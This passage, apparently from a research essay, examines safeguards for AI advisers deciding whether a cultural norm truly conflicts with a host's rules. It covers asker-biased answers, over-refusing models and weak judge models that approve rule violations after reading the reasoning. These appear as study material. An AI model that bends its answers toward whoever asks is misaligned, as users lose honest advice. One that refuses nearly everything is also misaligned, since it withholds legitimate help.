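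Making models more willing to help wouldn't solve this. Grok 4 helped with the highest share of requests about defeated rules, 58 percent, but it also helped with 33.5 percent of requests about fair rules.

Some caution is reasonable outside the experiment. The researchers wrote the cases so that a careful reader could tell that the rule was defeated, whereas a real adviser usually hears only from someone who wants to break the rule. That person's account may give the rule a purpose that suits them. The adviser therefore has to check the account rather than refuse everyone.

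### Safeguards and their weaknesses

As one safeguard, a system could study A's custom without knowing who is asking or what they want, record how probable it finds each purpose, and only then learn about the dinner. The adviser could also run it with the dispute included and look for changes, much as Mirtaheri and Belkin compared answers with and without a hint. This should reduce the pressure to please the guest, but it won't make the system think of a purpose it has missed, such as feeding ancestors. A purpose fixed in advance may also be so vague that someone can still choose a convenient reading later, so the system should say beforehand what the purpose implies for several specific dinners.

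An easier check is to describe the dispute twice, once as the guest and once as the host. If the system attributes a different purpose to A's norm each time, its answers are probably biased toward whoever asks. If it attributes the same purpose both times, this bias is less likely, but the answer could still be wrong.

The adviser could also ask a second system to argue for a rival purpose, and it might well suggest membership if the first system had left it out. But different models tend to make similar mistakes, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues warn that many systems may settle a contested question in the same way. If both systems' information about A comes from the same few travel books, they may not disagree much.

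Someone must then decide which system argued better, and a weak judge may do more harm than good. Howe and Carroll used an untrained copy of their small model to check whether answers followed the written principles. The copy correctly flagged some violations when it saw only the answer, but approved the same answers after reading the reasoning. A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, made this mistake in at most two of 60 cases. Pate and colleagues also found that models' opinions matched their own ratings of the arguments less closely than people's opinions matched theirs. The judge should therefore be a strong model or, better, a person who knows A.

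Asking affected members to confirm the purpose brings in knowledge that neither system has. But people readily endorse a reason that someone offers them, as McHugh and colleagues pointed out about moral judgments. The adviser should therefore ask what the custom is for before suggesting anything, and then offer several purposes in varying order, rather than ask a leading question like "Your custom is for reassuring hosts, isn't it?" A guest who wants to finish her food also has a reason to confirm any purpose that lets her, so the adviser should ask someone else from A too. A system can't do this before every dinner, but it could consult a range of members every few years.

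Showing the evidence lets users and members find mistakes for themselves. Howe and Carroll's results suggest showing observations, including those that count against the preferred purpose, instead of a persuasive argument. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also recommend showing several interpretations side by side. But the system still selects what to show, and a hungry guest may not read it.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a more automatic check from content moderation, in which a model judges each case under several paraphrases of the same policy and sends the case to a person if the verdicts differ. An adviser could do the same with narrow and broad statements of A's purpose. If the conflict is false only under the broadest one, the adviser should look again. This works only if the paraphrases differ in more than wording, since a system could easily produce five ways of saying "consideration".

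The last safeguard is to treat uncertain cases as true conflicts, so that A doesn't lose merely because nobody understands its custom. But the purpose of almost every custom is uncertain to some degree, and a system that took this too far would resemble the models that refuse nearly everything. Also, under Currie's fifth step, the host's norm wins a true conflict, so the guest from A would still end up finishing her food. Treating the conflict as true protects her only if the adviser then asks what she and the host would mind, or looks for a compromise.

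### What each mistake costs

How uncertain an adviser must be before treating a conflict as true depends on the harm each mistake would do. If the adviser wrongly finds a false conflict, A loses something, perhaps without anyone noticing, whereas wrongly finding a true conflict leads people to have an unnecessary discussion or give something up for no reason.

Suppose that correct answers cost nothing. The adviser should then treat a conflict as true whenever the chance that A has a stake is greater than

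cost of wrongly finding a true conflict ÷ (cost of wrongly finding a true conflict + cost of wrongly finding a false one).

The costs below are invented, and only their ratio within each row matters.

| Case | Cost of wrongly finding a false conflict | Cost of wrongly finding a true conflict | Treat as true if the chance of a stake is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| A guest from A at one dinner | 1 | 1 | 50% |
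| A guest from A who eats with people from B every week | 10 | 1 | 9% |
| A pregnant guest from Yasawa who may be served toxic fish | 1,000 | 1 | 0.1% |
| A hungry child from A whose dinner gets cold while the adults discuss it | 1 | 10 | 91% |

At a single dinner, leaving membership off the list changes the advice, because the chance of a stake falls from almost two-thirds to one-third, below the 50 percent threshold. For the weekly guest, both figures are far above the 9 percent threshold, so the adviser would ask her about the custom either way. Where wrongly dismissing a norm would be harmful, a low threshold gives some protection against an incomplete list. The hungry child should eat, since even with the full list the chance of a stake is far below 91 percent.

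An adviser can choose convenient estimates of loss as easily as convenient purposes. Someone who wants to find a false conflict need only decide that A's loss would be trivial. The adviser should therefore estimate the losses before the probabilities, and ask people in A how much they would lose if their norm were set aside.
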